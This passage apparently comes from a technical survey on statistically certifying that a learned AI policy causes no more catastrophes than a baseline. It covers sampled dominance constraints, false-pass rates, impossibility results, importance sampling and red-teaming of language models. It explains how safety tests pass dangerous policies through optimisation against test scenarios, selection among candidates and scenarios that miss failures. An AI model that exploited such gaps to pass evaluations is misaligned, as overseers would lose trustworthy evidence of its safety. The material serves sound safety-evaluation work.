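An optimiser tends to use up whatever the sampled constraint allows. Suppose the company that mixes the learned policy with the cautious one estimates catastrophe rates from 10,000 runs each of the baseline and the learned policy. It should see about 10 catastrophes from the baseline and 20 from the learned policy, and so use the learned policy in half of its runs. If it sees 13 and 18 instead, the sampled constraint with no tolerance allows the learned policy in 72% of runs, which gives the mixture a true catastrophe rate of 0.144%, well above the baseline's 0.1%. Because the optimiser goes right to the limit of the sampled constraint,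 about half of such samples lead to a mixture that violates the true constraint. A company that wants more confidence has to tighten the sampled constraint by a margin and give up some performance.

Hu and colleagues show that the set of decisions meeting the sampled constraint becomes arbitrarily close to the true set, with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast as the sample grows. They assume that the set of possible decisions is closed and bounded, that small changes in the decision cause limited changes in cost, and that the probability of very high costs falls off at least exponentially. Liu and Xu (2010) proved an exponential rate for the optimal decision.

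Even with an exponential rate, the estimate can need many scenarios when the important costs are rare. In the running example with a tolerance of 0.045, the learned policy should fail because its expected excess above 10 is 0.09 higher than the baseline's. It still passes about 18% of the time with 10,000 scenarios per policy, and about 0.2% with 100,000. This tolerance would also permit 500 extra catastrophes per million runs even if the distributions were known exactly.

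Dentcheva and Römisch prove in *Stability and Sensitivity of Stochastic Dominance Constrained Optimization Models* that the error in the estimated optimal value, meaning the performance of the best permitted decision, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This lets a company compute approximate confidence intervals for the optimal value. The theorem requires bounded outcomes, a unique best decision, and a form of the Slater condition, so some decision other than the baseline must satisfy the constraint with slack. The theorem concerns only performance, so a narrow interval doesn't mean that the chosen policy satisfies the true constraint.

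Sample average approximation compares expected excesses at many levels, so it addresses a distribution and not only its mean. But these results are about large samples, so the company cannot use them to determine how large a violation remains in the policy it has just computed.

### The scenario approach

The scenario approach, introduced by Calafiore and Campi in *Uncertain convex programs* (2005), gives an exact finite-sample guarantee for a different kind of constraint. The decision must satisfy a condition, such as keeping the cost below a limit, in every sampled scenario rather than on average. The guarantee covers the probability $V$ that the decision violates the condition in a new scenario.

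For a convex problem with $d$ decision variables and $N$ sampled scenarios, the theorem of Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, is

$$P(V > \varepsilon) \le \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The right-hand side is the chance of fewer than $d$ heads in $N$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\varepsilon$. Campi and Garatti prove that it is exact for one class of problems, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions.

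With one decision variable, the formula reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, as in the test with no catastrophes, and again gives about 3,000 scenarios for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ at 95% confidence. Ten variables require about 15,700 scenarios, and 100 require about 117,000. A neural network with a billion parameters would need around a trillion, and the formula would not apply to it anyway because its training problem is not convex.

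A company could use this method to compare a policy with a baseline by requiring the new policy to cost no more than the baseline in each sampled scenario. The theorem then limits the probability that it costs more in a new one. If that probability is at most $\varepsilon$, then at every cost level

$$P(C_\pi > x) \le P(C_0 > x) + \varepsilon.$$

This bounds the whole distribution, up to an error of $\varepsilon$. But with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound on the new policy's catastrophe rate is 0.002, which is the rate of the learned policy the company is trying to rule out. The condition is also much stricter than dominance, which doesn't compare the policies scenario by scenario.

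The theorem limits how often the policy violates the condition, but not by how much. If the new policy costs more than the baseline in one run out of 1,000, the formula is the same whether the extra cost is 1 or 100,000. *Worst-Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* derives a separate upper bound on the size of the violation. Such a bound needs information that the sampled costs can't supply, such as a limit on how quickly cost can change from one scenario to a similar one.

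If the company keeps some scenarios out of training, the number it needs no longer depends on the number of parameters. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, train a policy on one set of environments and verify it on another. One example is a drone that must reach a target in different wind conditions. The policy is fixed before verification starts, so the way it was trained doesn't matter. If the tester knew the policy's exact performance in each environment, about 3,000 verification environments would be enough to show that performance falls below the worst observed value in at most 0.1% of new ones. In practice the tester sees only sample flights, so Schnitzer and colleagues calculate a lower bound on performance in each environment and extend the theorem to allow for the chance that some of these bounds are wrong.

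In this guarantee, each scenario is an environment rather than a single run. Performance in an environment is an average over runs, such as the probability of reaching the target in a given wind. A drone that crashes on one flight in 1,000 in every kind of weather succeeds 99.9% of the time in each environment, so a guarantee of 99% performance would hold in all of them. A company worried about single crashes has to treat each flight as a scenario.

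### Policies that are trained again

So far we have considered the future costs of a single trained policy. Many companies repeatedly retrain on new data and deploy the result, perhaps for thousands of products or customers. Each training sample leads to a slightly different policy, which adds risk. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) measures CVaR over the training sample and the future outcome together.

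They compare the result with the best CVaR achievable by someone who knows the true distribution, and split the gap into two parts. The expected post-sample regret is the average amount by which the chosen action's own CVaR exceeds the best achievable CVaR. The sample-risk premium is the additional tail risk from pooling the outcomes of different training runs. The premium is always zero for mean cost, because the mean of the pooled outcomes is the average of the separate means.

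In their smallest example, one action always costs 1, while the other costs 0 with probability 3/4 and 2 with probability 1/4. Both have a CVaR of 1 over the worst half of outcomes. The learner chooses the fixed cost if its first training observation is bad and the gamble otherwise. The pooled costs are then 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 9/16, 4/16 and 3/16, and the CVaR of the worst half is 1.25. The premium is 0.25 even though every individual policy is optimal. It arises because the pooled worst half includes all the runs with the fixed cost of 1, whereas only half of them are included when each action is judged separately. The additional runs replace gambles that cost 0.

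More data reduces the premium, but sometimes slowly. Besbes and Rieger calculated both parts of the gap for a retailer who uses sample average approximation to decide how much stock to order, with CVaR taken over the worst 10% of outcomes. Increasing the number of past observations from 110 to 1,630 divided the post-sample regret by about 16 but the premium by only about three, so the premium's share of the gap rose from 76% to 95%. In this problem, the cost at which the tail begins has a noticeable probability of occurring and changes with the order size. Under these conditions, the premium shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the post-sample regret like $1/n$. In their problems with smoothly distributed costs, the two parts shrink at the same rate, but the premium still made up 74% to 94% of the gap.

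The theory covers decisions that consist of a single number, so these percentages are weak evidence about a language model. But the distinction applies to any company that retrains its policy. A test of this month's policy measures only that policy, so passing it doesn't bound the pooled tail of all the versions the same procedure will produce.

### Using the baseline's own logs

Running an untested policy thousands of times may be too dangerous. If the baseline chooses its actions partly at random and has kept records, the company can estimate the new policy's costs without running it. It multiplies the outcome of each logged run by a weight, the probability that the new policy would have taken the logged actions divided by the probability that the baseline took them. For a run with states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, the weight is

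$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The weighted average is correct on average if the baseline gives some probability to everything the new policy might do. It can estimate the mean cost or the probability that the cost exceeds any chosen level. A deterministic baseline works only if the new policy takes the same actions.

Reweighting works badly for actions the baseline rarely takes. Suppose half of the learned policy's catastrophes come from an action it takes once in 1,000 runs and the baseline takes once in 10,000. A log of 10,000 baseline runs has a 37% chance of not containing the action, in which case the estimated catastrophe rate would be about half the true rate. If the log contains the action once, that run counts ten times. To estimate this part of the catastrophe rate as precisely as direct testing would, the company needs about ten times as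 many logged runs. Over many steps the ratios multiply, so ten actions that are each twice as likely under the learned policy give a run a weight of 1,024.

High-confidence policy improvement, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, adds a safety test to this estimate. The company uses part of its logs to find a promising policy and the rest to calculate a lower bound on that policy's expected return. It deploys the policy only if the bound is at least the baseline's performance, and otherwise keeps the baseline. The probability of deploying a policy with a lower expected return than the baseline is at most $\delta$, the error the company allows.

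Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Hi-CoLA*, use the same kind of bound to control buses that can leave their route to pick up passengers. They scale the return $R_i$ of each run to lie between 0 and 1, cap the weighted return at a value $\kappa$, and calculate

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i M_i - \frac{7\kappa\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n-1}\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(M)}, \qquad M_i = \min(R_iW_i,\kappa).$$

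The cap keeps a few very large weights from dominating the estimate. It can only lower the estimated return, so the lower bound stays valid. Capping weighted costs instead would underestimate harm, most of all in the runs with the largest weighted costs.

This bounds only the mean cost, so it can approve a policy with a worse tail. In the easiest case, the logs come from the learned policy itself and every weight is 1. With 10,000 runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the two deductions then add up to about 0.2 on the example's cost scale. The learned policy's mean cost is 0.48, so the company could say with 95% confidence that it is below about 0.7. The baseline's mean cost is 1.09, so the learned policy passes even though it has twice as many catastrophes as the baseline.

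Holding out data for a test leaves less for learning, and a policy that looks good on one half often fails on the other when effects are small. Testing every candidate on all the data avoids the split but requires a correction for the number of candidates. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to avoid both problems. It shortlists policies with a rule that depends only slightly on any single record, an idea from the mathematics of data privacy. Because the shortlist reveals little about the sample, the company can test those policies on the same data with a modest correction.

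With $M$ policies on the list and $K$ outcomes to protect, the finite-sample version subtracts a margin of

$$\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2L}{n}} + \frac{3RL}{n}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{3MK}{2\delta},$$

from each estimated difference between a policy and the baseline. Here $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weighted differences, and $R$ grows as the rarest action in the original experiment becomes rarer. Cutting the list from 10,000 policies to ten shrinks the first term by about a third, as if the company had 2.2 times as much data. The correction for how the list was chosen takes back some of this gain. On data from an experiment with text-message notifications, Cho and colleagues report that their method identified safe policies up to four times as often as other approaches.

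SNPL protects several outcomes at once, but it bounds the mean of each one. A company can still use it on the tail, because the probability of a catastrophe is the mean of an outcome that is 1 if a catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise. By defining one such outcome for each of several cost levels, the company could check several points of the distribution, but not the levels between them or above the highest one.

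The company has to choose the tolerance carefully in that case. SNPL lets the company accept a small proportional drop in an outcome where higher values are better. If the outcome is the share of runs without a catastrophe, a 1% drop takes the baseline's 99.9% down to 98.9%, which permits 11 times as many catastrophes. Setting the tolerance to zero prevents this but makes the amount of data decisive. With two actions that the experiment chose equally often, a single candidate policy and one protected outcome, it takes about 41,000 records just to bring the second term of the margin down to 0.001.

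## When does a policy pass although its catastrophes are worse?

In the running example, the learned policy causes twice as many catastrophes as the baseline, so it would fail both dominance constraints if the company knew the true distributions. However, it sometimes passes on a finite set of scenarios, and we can calculate how often.

### The chance of a false pass

Suppose the company runs each policy on 1,000 independent scenarios and accepts the learned policy if its recorded costs dominate the baseline's. The learned policy should go wrong in about 30 runs and the baseline in about 100, so the learned policy will almost never have more failures in total, and the result depends on the number of catastrophes. Under both the first-order and the second-order constraint, the learned policy passes if it has no more catastrophes than the baseline.

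The number of times a rare event happens in many independent runs approximately follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is $m$, the probability of exactly $k$ events is $e^{-m}m^k/k!$. Here the expected number is 1 for the baseline's count $K_0$ and 2 for the learned policy's, so

$$P(\text{pass}) \approx \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} e^{-2}\,\frac{2^k}{k!}\,P(K_0 \ge k) \approx 0.394.$$

| Catastrophes under the learned policy | Probability | Chance that the baseline has at least as many | Contribution |
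|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 100% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 63.2% | 17.1% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 26.4% | 7.2% |
| 3 or more | 32.3% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| Total | 100% | | 39.4% |

Only about a third of the false passes come from tests in which the learned policy has no catastrophe. In the rest, it has at least one, but the baseline happens to have as many or more.

The same calculation works for other sample sizes and rates.

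| Scenarios per policy | Baseline's catastrophe rate | Learned policy's catastrophe rate | Chance that the learned policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 39% |

The first and last rows give the same result because it depends on the expected numbers of catastrophes, which are 1 and 2 in both rows. When catastrophes are ten times rarer and the company still uses 1,000 scenarios, nearly all false passes occur in tests where the learned policy has no catastrophe.

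Running both policies on the same scenarios helps only if there are enough scenarios. Even in the most favourable case described earlier, the learned policy passes if none of its additional catastrophes appears. The chance of that is 37% with 1,000 shared scenarios and about 0.005% with 10,000.

### Costs larger than any on record

The example gives every catastrophe a cost of 100. In reality, some catastrophes are far worse than others, and the worst may be the rarest. An empirical CVaR is an average of recorded costs, so it cannot exceed the largest cost in the sample.

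Suppose a policy's loss exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-1.5}$, for every $x$ above 1. This tail is heavy, so a loss ten times as large is only about 32 times as rare. The worst 0.1% of runs have losses of at least 100, with an average of 300. In a sample of 1,000 runs, the worst 0.1% is one run, so the estimate of that average is the largest loss observed. This estimate is below the true value of 300 in 82% of samples and below 128 in half of them.

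If the company knew that the baseline's CVaR for the worst 0.1% was 200, this policy would look better than the baseline in 70% of samples, although its CVaR is one and a half times as high. The error is hard to detect from the sample, because most samples that miss the extreme costs look much like samples from a policy without such costs.

### The baseline's tail is a sample too

A test of 1,000 baseline runs has a 37% chance of containing no catastrophe. The highest cost in the baseline sample is then 10, and the sampled constraint rejects any policy that ever exceeds it. A policy with half the baseline's catastrophe rate has at least one catastrophe in 39% of tests, so it would fail 39% of the time against such a sample. Averaged over all possible baseline samples, it fails about 18% of the time.

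Bad luck in the baseline's runs makes the learned policy more likely to pass. If the baseline happens to have three catastrophes in 1,000 runs, the learned policy passes 86% of the time. This matters most when the company records the baseline once and uses that record for years. A log with three catastrophes would allow every later policy a catastrophe rate of about 0.3%, three times the rate people had accepted.

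With continuous costs, the sampled constraint can be extremely strict. When we compare two samples of size $n$ from the same continuous distribution rank by rank, the number of ranks at which the first sample has the larger value is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $n$ (Del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán, 2018, *Some indices to measure departures from stochastic order*). With 1,000 runs each, a policy identical to the baseline would therefore satisfy the first-order constraint in only one test out of 1,001. A company whose constraint rejects everything will probably add a tolerance, but a tolerance large enough to allow for this noise can also pass a policy that makes a rare event twice as likely.

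### Trying many policies

Suppose the company has 20 candidates, all with twice the baseline's catastrophe rate, and tests each one against the baseline on 1,000 fresh scenarios per policy. About eight should pass, and the chance that none does is roughly one in 23,000. If the company instead compares all 20 with the same 1,000 baseline runs, the chance that at least one passes is still 98%. With 10,000 fresh scenarios per policy in each test, the chance that at least one passes is about 55%.

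Having a good candidate in the pool doesn't solve the problem. If one of the 20 has half the baseline's catastrophe rate and the other 19 have double, the good one passes 82% of the time, but on average seven or eight of the others pass too. Only about one in ten of the approved policies is the safe one. If the company picks the approved policy with the best ordinary performance, and taking risks improves ordinary performance, it will probably pick one of the dangerous ones.

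The company may not realise how many candidates it has tried. Each time it restarted training, adjusted a setting or tested another saved version after a disappointing result, it tried another candidate. The correction for many candidates described earlier requires this count and a test with a known error rate. The plain sampled constraint has no known error rate, because its chance of a false pass can be 4% or 83% depending on how rare catastrophes are.

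### Training on the same scenarios

An optimiser makes selection much more powerful, because it can adjust the policy's behaviour separately for each kind of situation. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of situation, and in each the policy can take a shortcut that avoids ordinary failures but causes a catastrophe 2% of the time. A training set of 1,000 scenarios has about ten of each kind. For any one kind, the chance that the shortcut causes no catastrophe in ten tries is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%.

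An optimiser that takes the shortcut wherever the training scenarios show no catastrophe will use it in about 82 of the 100 kinds. The resulting policy causes no catastrophes on the training scenarios, but its true catastrophe rate is 1.6%, 16 times the baseline's. Ten times as many training scenarios would reduce the true rate to about 0.27%, still well above the baseline's 0.1%, and the policy would still cause no catastrophes on them.

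Fixing failures by hand can have the same effect. Suppose the learned policy's catastrophes come from 2,000 triggers, each occurring in one run per million. A test on 1,000 scenarios reveals about two of them. If the developers fix those two and run the same scenarios again, the learned policy passes with no catastrophes, but 1,998 triggers remain and the true catastrophe rate has hardly changed.

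A test on fresh scenarios would expose the policy that takes shortcuts, since 1,000 new runs should include about 16 catastrophes. But if the developers change the policy in response to the result, those scenarios become training data, and testing on them again no longer works.

### Events the scenarios leave out

In all the cases so far, enough fresh scenarios would eventually reveal the problem. But no number of scenarios will reveal it if the process that generates them never produces the situations in which the catastrophes happen.

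Suppose three quarters of the learned policy's catastrophes occur in very long conversations, which are rare in deployment, while every test scenario is a single prompt. The baseline's catastrophes are unrelated to conversation length. The learned policy's catastrophe rate in the test is about 0.05%, half the baseline's, although its true rate is twice the baseline's. It passes 82% of the time with 1,000 scenarios, 92% with 10,000 and practically always with 100,000. A policy that really is twice as safe would get the same results, so adding more of these scenarios only makes the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

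If the missing situations are instead the ones in which the baseline fails, the constraint holds the learned policy to a stricter standard than people have accepted. Neither error shows up in the recorded costs, so finding it requires some other knowledge of how people will use the system.

### Why no test can establish dominance everywhere

The sampled constraint is a crude rule, but when cost distributions are continuous, no statistical test that has to cover the whole range of costs can avoid false passes without rejecting every good policy.

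Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, point out that the usual tests can never establish dominance, because they assume it unless the data show otherwise. Del Barrio and colleagues complain that some practitioners treat passing such a test as proof of an improvement. To establish dominance, a company needs the stricter test described earlier, which approves a policy only if the data rule out non-dominance.

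Such a test needs a limit on how often it wrongly approves a policy. Suppose it has at most a 5% chance of approving any policy that does not dominate the baseline. Then, by the following argument, it also has at most a 5% chance of approving any policy that does.

1. Take any policy that truly dominates the baseline, and let $p$ be the probability that the test approves it after $n$ runs.
2. Alter the policy so that, with a tiny probability $\delta$ in each run, its cost lands above some very high level. Choose the level so that the baseline exceeds it with probability less than $\delta$. Such a level always exists, because the baseline's probability of exceeding a cost falls continuously to zero. The altered policy is now more likely than the baseline to exceed that level, so it does not dominate.
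3. The alteration affects none of the $n$ runs with probability at least $1 - n\delta$. In that case the data are exactly what they would have been without it. The test therefore approves the altered policy with probability at least $p - n\delta$.
4. The test may approve the altered policy at most 5% of the time, so $p \le 0.05 + n\delta$.
5. Since $\delta$ can be as small as we like, $p$ can't be more than 5%.

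For example, with a million runs and an alteration that happens once in a billion, $p$ is at most 5.1%. In *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement*, Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2018) say that the best possible test is the "no data" test, which ignores the results and approves a policy at random 5% of the time. They credit the proof to Berger (1988), who gave it for a single sample, and note that it extends easily to two samples. The argument does not involve altering the baseline, so knowing the baseline's distribution perfectly would not help.

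The difficulty arises even without contrived alterations. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues point out that one normal distribution can dominate another only if their variances are equal. Suppose the baseline's costs are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a new policy's are normal with mean $-1$ and standard deviation 1.2. The new policy is less likely than the baseline to exceed any cost level below 5, and the baseline exceeds 5 only once in about 3.5 million runs. But the new policy is nearly three times as likely as the baseline to exceed 6. A company with 10,000 runs would almost certainly have no data on costs above 5, where the new policy is worse.

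Davidson and Duclos show that if a standard test checks every recorded cost level, it can never establish that a new policy dominates the baseline. At each level, the test measures how many standard errors separate the rates at which the two policies exceed that level, and it establishes dominance only if the smallest of these figures is above a critical value, such as 1.645. If the new policy looks better at every level, the highest recorded cost must come from the baseline. Just below that cost, one baseline run exceeds the level and no run of the new policy does. That difference is about one standard error, whether there are 100 runs or 100 million, so the smallest figure never reaches the critical value.

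Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, collect many other statistical problems with the same structure and give a general condition. If every good case has bad cases, or mixtures of bad cases, arbitrarily close to it, a test can't approve good cases more often than it is allowed to approve bad ones. They trace the idea to a 1956 paper by Bahadur and Savage about the mean. As *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) explains, a small probability placed far out in the tail can change the mean substantially while hardly affecting any statistic computed from a sample.

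Second-order dominance requires the learned policy's mean cost to be no higher than the baseline's, so a company needs an upper bound on the policy's mean cost before it can approve the policy. If the company knows only that costs can't be negative, it can calculate a lower bound, which shows that the policy is at least a certain amount harmful. But it can't get a reliable upper bound from the sample alone, because one very rare and very large cost could put the true mean above it. According to *A More Robust t-Test* (2020), useful inference about a mean needs an assumption beyond the existence of moments, such as known limits on the data or a particular shape for the tail. For a learned policy, the extra information might be a maximum possible cost or a likelihood-ratio cap, which limits how many times more probable any action can be under the policy than under the baseline.

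### Dominance on a restricted range

The usual response is to test dominance only between two chosen cost levels. Berger proposed this restricted dominance for one sample, and Davidson and Duclos developed it for two. The argument above doesn't apply to the restricted test, because a tiny alteration can't reverse a clear difference at cost levels that both policies often exceed.

Davidson and Duclos also give an ethical reason for the restriction, based on measuring poverty. They suggest that everyone below some income is in such severe difficulty that their exact income need not matter, and it is enough to count them. They acknowledge that this may be controversial but consider it unavoidable in practice. The equivalent for costs is to count how often a policy exceeds the top of the range and ignore by how much. This protects a decision-maker who regards all outcomes above that point as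 equally bad. If the top of the range is the level at which one person dies, an accident that kills a thousand people counts no more than one that kills one person.

A company could choose the top of the range for ethical or regulatory reasons, or use the longest range over which its data support dominance. Davidson and Duclos warn against confusing these two ranges, because the second depends on the sample size. In the running example with 1,000 runs per policy, the data usually support a range that ends below 10. Over that range, the learned policy goes wrong in about 3% of runs and the baseline in about 10%, a difference of more than six standard errors. The learned policy therefore passes the restricted test easily, and its extra catastrophes do not affect the result.

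To extend the range to catastrophes, the company needs to have seen at least five of them under the baseline, even if the new policy has had none. If the two policies were equally dangerous, the first five catastrophes would all come from the baseline one time in 32, and five is the smallest number for which this chance is below 5%. A normal approximation gives three, because the difference is about $\sqrt{k}$ standard errors when the baseline has $k$ runs above a level and the new policy has none. But the approximation is poor for such small counts, and the first three catastrophes would all come from the baseline one time in eight.

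Even a policy that never causes a catastrophe can't pass until the baseline has caused about five. The baseline reaches that number in fewer than 1% of tests with 1,000 runs of each policy, and in about 97% with 10,000 runs. The significance tests in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* also rely on a normal approximation for large samples. They should be reliable for common differences between models, but much less so for a difference of two or three catastrophes.

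Other relaxations measure how much of the distribution violates dominance. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues use the share of quantiles at which the new distribution is worse. *A contamination model for approximate stochastic order* (2014) instead measures the fraction of each distribution that must be removed for dominance to hold among the rest. Valid tests exist for both measures. Both depend only on how costs are ranked, so squaring every cost leaves them unchanged, unlike the violation ratio in almost stochastic dominance.

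For a rare catastrophe, however, these measures are small by construction. The learned policy's violation is 0.1% on either measure, so it would pass at any tolerance of 0.1% or more. If all its ordinary failures became catastrophes, its catastrophe rate would be 30 times the baseline's, but its violation would be only 2.9%. A researcher comparing two training programmes for athletes could reasonably accept that 3% of athletes do slightly worse, but in a safety test, the fraction that the tolerance ignores may be the part the company needed to check.

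### When a test can work

The impossibility argument works only if there is a cost level that the baseline almost never exceeds but an altered policy could. No such level exists if costs can take only a few values and the baseline reaches the highest one reasonably often. Davidson and Duclos therefore make an exception for discrete data, and for data in which all values beyond some point are treated as equal, provided the extreme value has enough probability.

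The running example meets this condition if 100 is the highest possible cost. Dominance then requires only two comparisons, one for all failures and one for catastrophes, and the company can test both. A policy that causes half as many catastrophes as the baseline has a good chance of passing with the 37,000 runs per policy calculated earlier.

*Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that lets the company check the results after every run and stop at any time. The company starts with an imaginary balance of 1 and runs the two policies in pairs. Before each pair, it stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of the balance on the new policy being safer. If only the baseline has a catastrophe, the balance is multiplied by $1+\lambda$. If only the new policy has one, the balance is multiplied by $1-\lambda$. Otherwise it stays the same. If the new policy is no safer, the chance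 that the balance ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

This bet concerns only one cost level, and no single bet can test for dominance at every level. For example, the earlier mixture, which uses the learned policy in 40% of runs and the cautious policy in the rest, first-order dominates the baseline, although neither policy does so alone. Because neither policy dominates, a valid bet must not be profitable on average under either one. Its average payoff under the mixture is a weighted average of its payoffs under the two policies, so it can't be profitable there either. Arnold and colleagues therefore keep a separate balance for each cost level and approve the new policy only when the smallest balance reaches 20.

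Suppose a new policy fails in 3% of runs and causes catastrophes in 0.05%, and the company stakes the ideal fraction at each level from the start. The balance for all failures would reach 20 after roughly 140 pairs of runs, while the balance for catastrophes would take about 35,000. A company that stopped when the first balance reached 20 would have done only 0.4% of the runs it needs for catastrophes.

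For continuous costs, Arnold and colleagues also have to restrict the range of cost levels, and their guarantee that the test eventually approves a good policy requires a minimum gap between the two policies at every level in that range. At catastrophic levels, this gap can't be larger than the baseline's catastrophe rate, because a new policy can at best cause no catastrophes. A company that requires a gap of one percentage point therefore excludes from the range any catastrophe that the baseline causes less than 1% of the time.

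The company can measure harm in discrete levels, such as no harm, ordinary failure and catastrophe. The test then counts catastrophes without comparing their severity, because the top level includes all of them. Adding a higher level for disasters would again require a lot of data. If the baseline causes a disaster once in a million runs, the company would need about five million baseline runs before it could expect to approve even a policy that never causes one.

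## Can rare catastrophes be found or extrapolated from limited tests?

A company that can't run millions of tests has two ways to learn more from each one. It can test mostly in scenarios where failure is likely and adjust the estimated failure rate to account for that choice, or it can fit a curve to moderately bad outcomes and extend it to catastrophic ones.

### Testing where failure is likely

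Importance sampling draws scenarios from a distribution $q$ in which failures are common, instead of the real distribution $p$, and weights each run to compensate. For a random scenario $S$ with cost $C$,

$$P_p(C > x) = E_q\!\left[\frac{p(S)}{q(S)}\,\mathbf{1}\{C > x\}\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{C > x\}$ is 1 if the cost exceeds $x$ and 0 otherwise. If $q$ makes a scenario 50 times as common as it is in deployment, each run on it counts one fiftieth. Reweighting the baseline's logs uses the same kind of weights, but here the tester can choose $q$. The identity holds only if $q$ gives some probability to every scenario that could lead to a failure.

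Suppose half of the learned policy's catastrophes come from prompts about medicine and half from prompts about electrical repairs. Each subject makes up 1% of prompts, and the policy has a catastrophe on 10% of the prompts in each, for the usual total of 0.2%. A tester who knows this can draw prompts only from these subjects, half from each. Every run then has a weight of 0.02, and the tester needs about 1/55 as many runs as ordinary sampling for the same precision.

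Now suppose the tester knows only about the medical prompts. They draw a medical prompt in half of the runs and an electrical prompt only once in 10,000 runs. A test of 1,000 runs should include about 50 medical catastrophes, which give an estimated rate of 0.1% with an apparent standard error of 0.014 percentage points. In 99% of tests, no electrical catastrophe occurs, and the company would conclude that the learned policy is as safe as the baseline. In the other 1%, a single electrical catastrophe has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 10%. The estimates average 0.2% over many tests, as the identity implies, but almost every test gives half the true rate. The variance is 50 times that of ordinary sampling, and the company can't detect this from a test that contains none of the large weights.

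A common safeguard is to draw half of the scenarios from the real distribution. This caps each run's weight at 2, which limits how much one run can distort the estimate. But there would still be a 60% chance that 1,000 runs include no electrical catastrophes.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to a chatbot's replies instead of its prompts. They add a vector to the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

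Testing a single reply per prompt can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 ordinary random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

The accuracy check covers only requests for which ordinary sampling produced at least one harmful reply. It therefore gives little evidence about the smallest estimates, such as five in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4. Angell and colleagues also blend the original model into the unsafe one at each token. This keeps every reply the original model could give possible, but the weights can still become huge, as they can for logged runs with many steps. With an equal blend, a reply of 100 tokens could have a weight as large as $2^{100}$. They also switch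 to the original model after the first few tokens, which keeps the weights much smaller.

### Learning where an agent fails

A tester often doesn't know which scenarios are dangerous. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict which scenarios would cause failures in two simulated agents, a racing car that could hit a wall and a humanoid robot that could fall over. The final agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the researchers trained the network on failures recorded earlier in training, when the agents were weaker.

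The search for a failure sampled 1,000 race tracks or 10,000 starting poses from the real distribution, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated these steps until the agent failed.

| Median number of runs | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
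| To estimate the failure rate, importance sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

The search figures are medians over five agents. The estimation figures are the number of runs needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence.

Guided search reduced the number of runs needed to find a failure by factors of about 200 and 3,100, but importance sampling reduced the number needed to estimate the failure rate by factors of only about 14 and 34. The reduction was smaller for importance sampling because estimating a rate requires samples from every weak spot, while a search needs to find only one.

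Random testing can miss failures this rare. The humanoid failed once in 110,000 runs, so 300,000 random runs, slightly more than its entire training, would have a 6.5% chance of including no failures. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 330,000 runs. For an agent that fails with probability $p$ per run, the paper's appendix gives a chance of more than 50% of seeing no failure in $2/p$ runs, but the correct figure is about $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%. The chance is above 50% only for fewer than about $0.69/p$ runs.

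Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved at different points in training. Under random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the test couldn't rank them. The version chosen using importance sampling was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. The agents did not become steadily safer during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

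Uesato and colleagues' approach assumes that the final agent fails in situations similar to those where its earlier versions failed. If the predictor underestimates the danger of some situations, the estimated failure rate will often be too low, as in the example with electrical prompts. Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates against millions of random runs in a simulator, but a company testing a real car could not.

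### Finding failures without a rate

Much testing of language models looks for failures without recording how likely each prompt would be in ordinary use. In red teaming, people or programs try many prompts and concentrate on those that make the model fail. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that this shows where and how a model fails, but not how likely it is to fail.

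A failure on a realistic prompt can refute dominance even if its rate is unknown, provided it is worse than any failure of the baseline. Otherwise, the tester needs to know how common the failures are. For example, prompts that make up 0.15% of traffic and always lead to catastrophe would refute dominance, because the baseline's catastrophe rate is only 0.1%. A search that finds no failures can't establish dominance, since it may have missed some.

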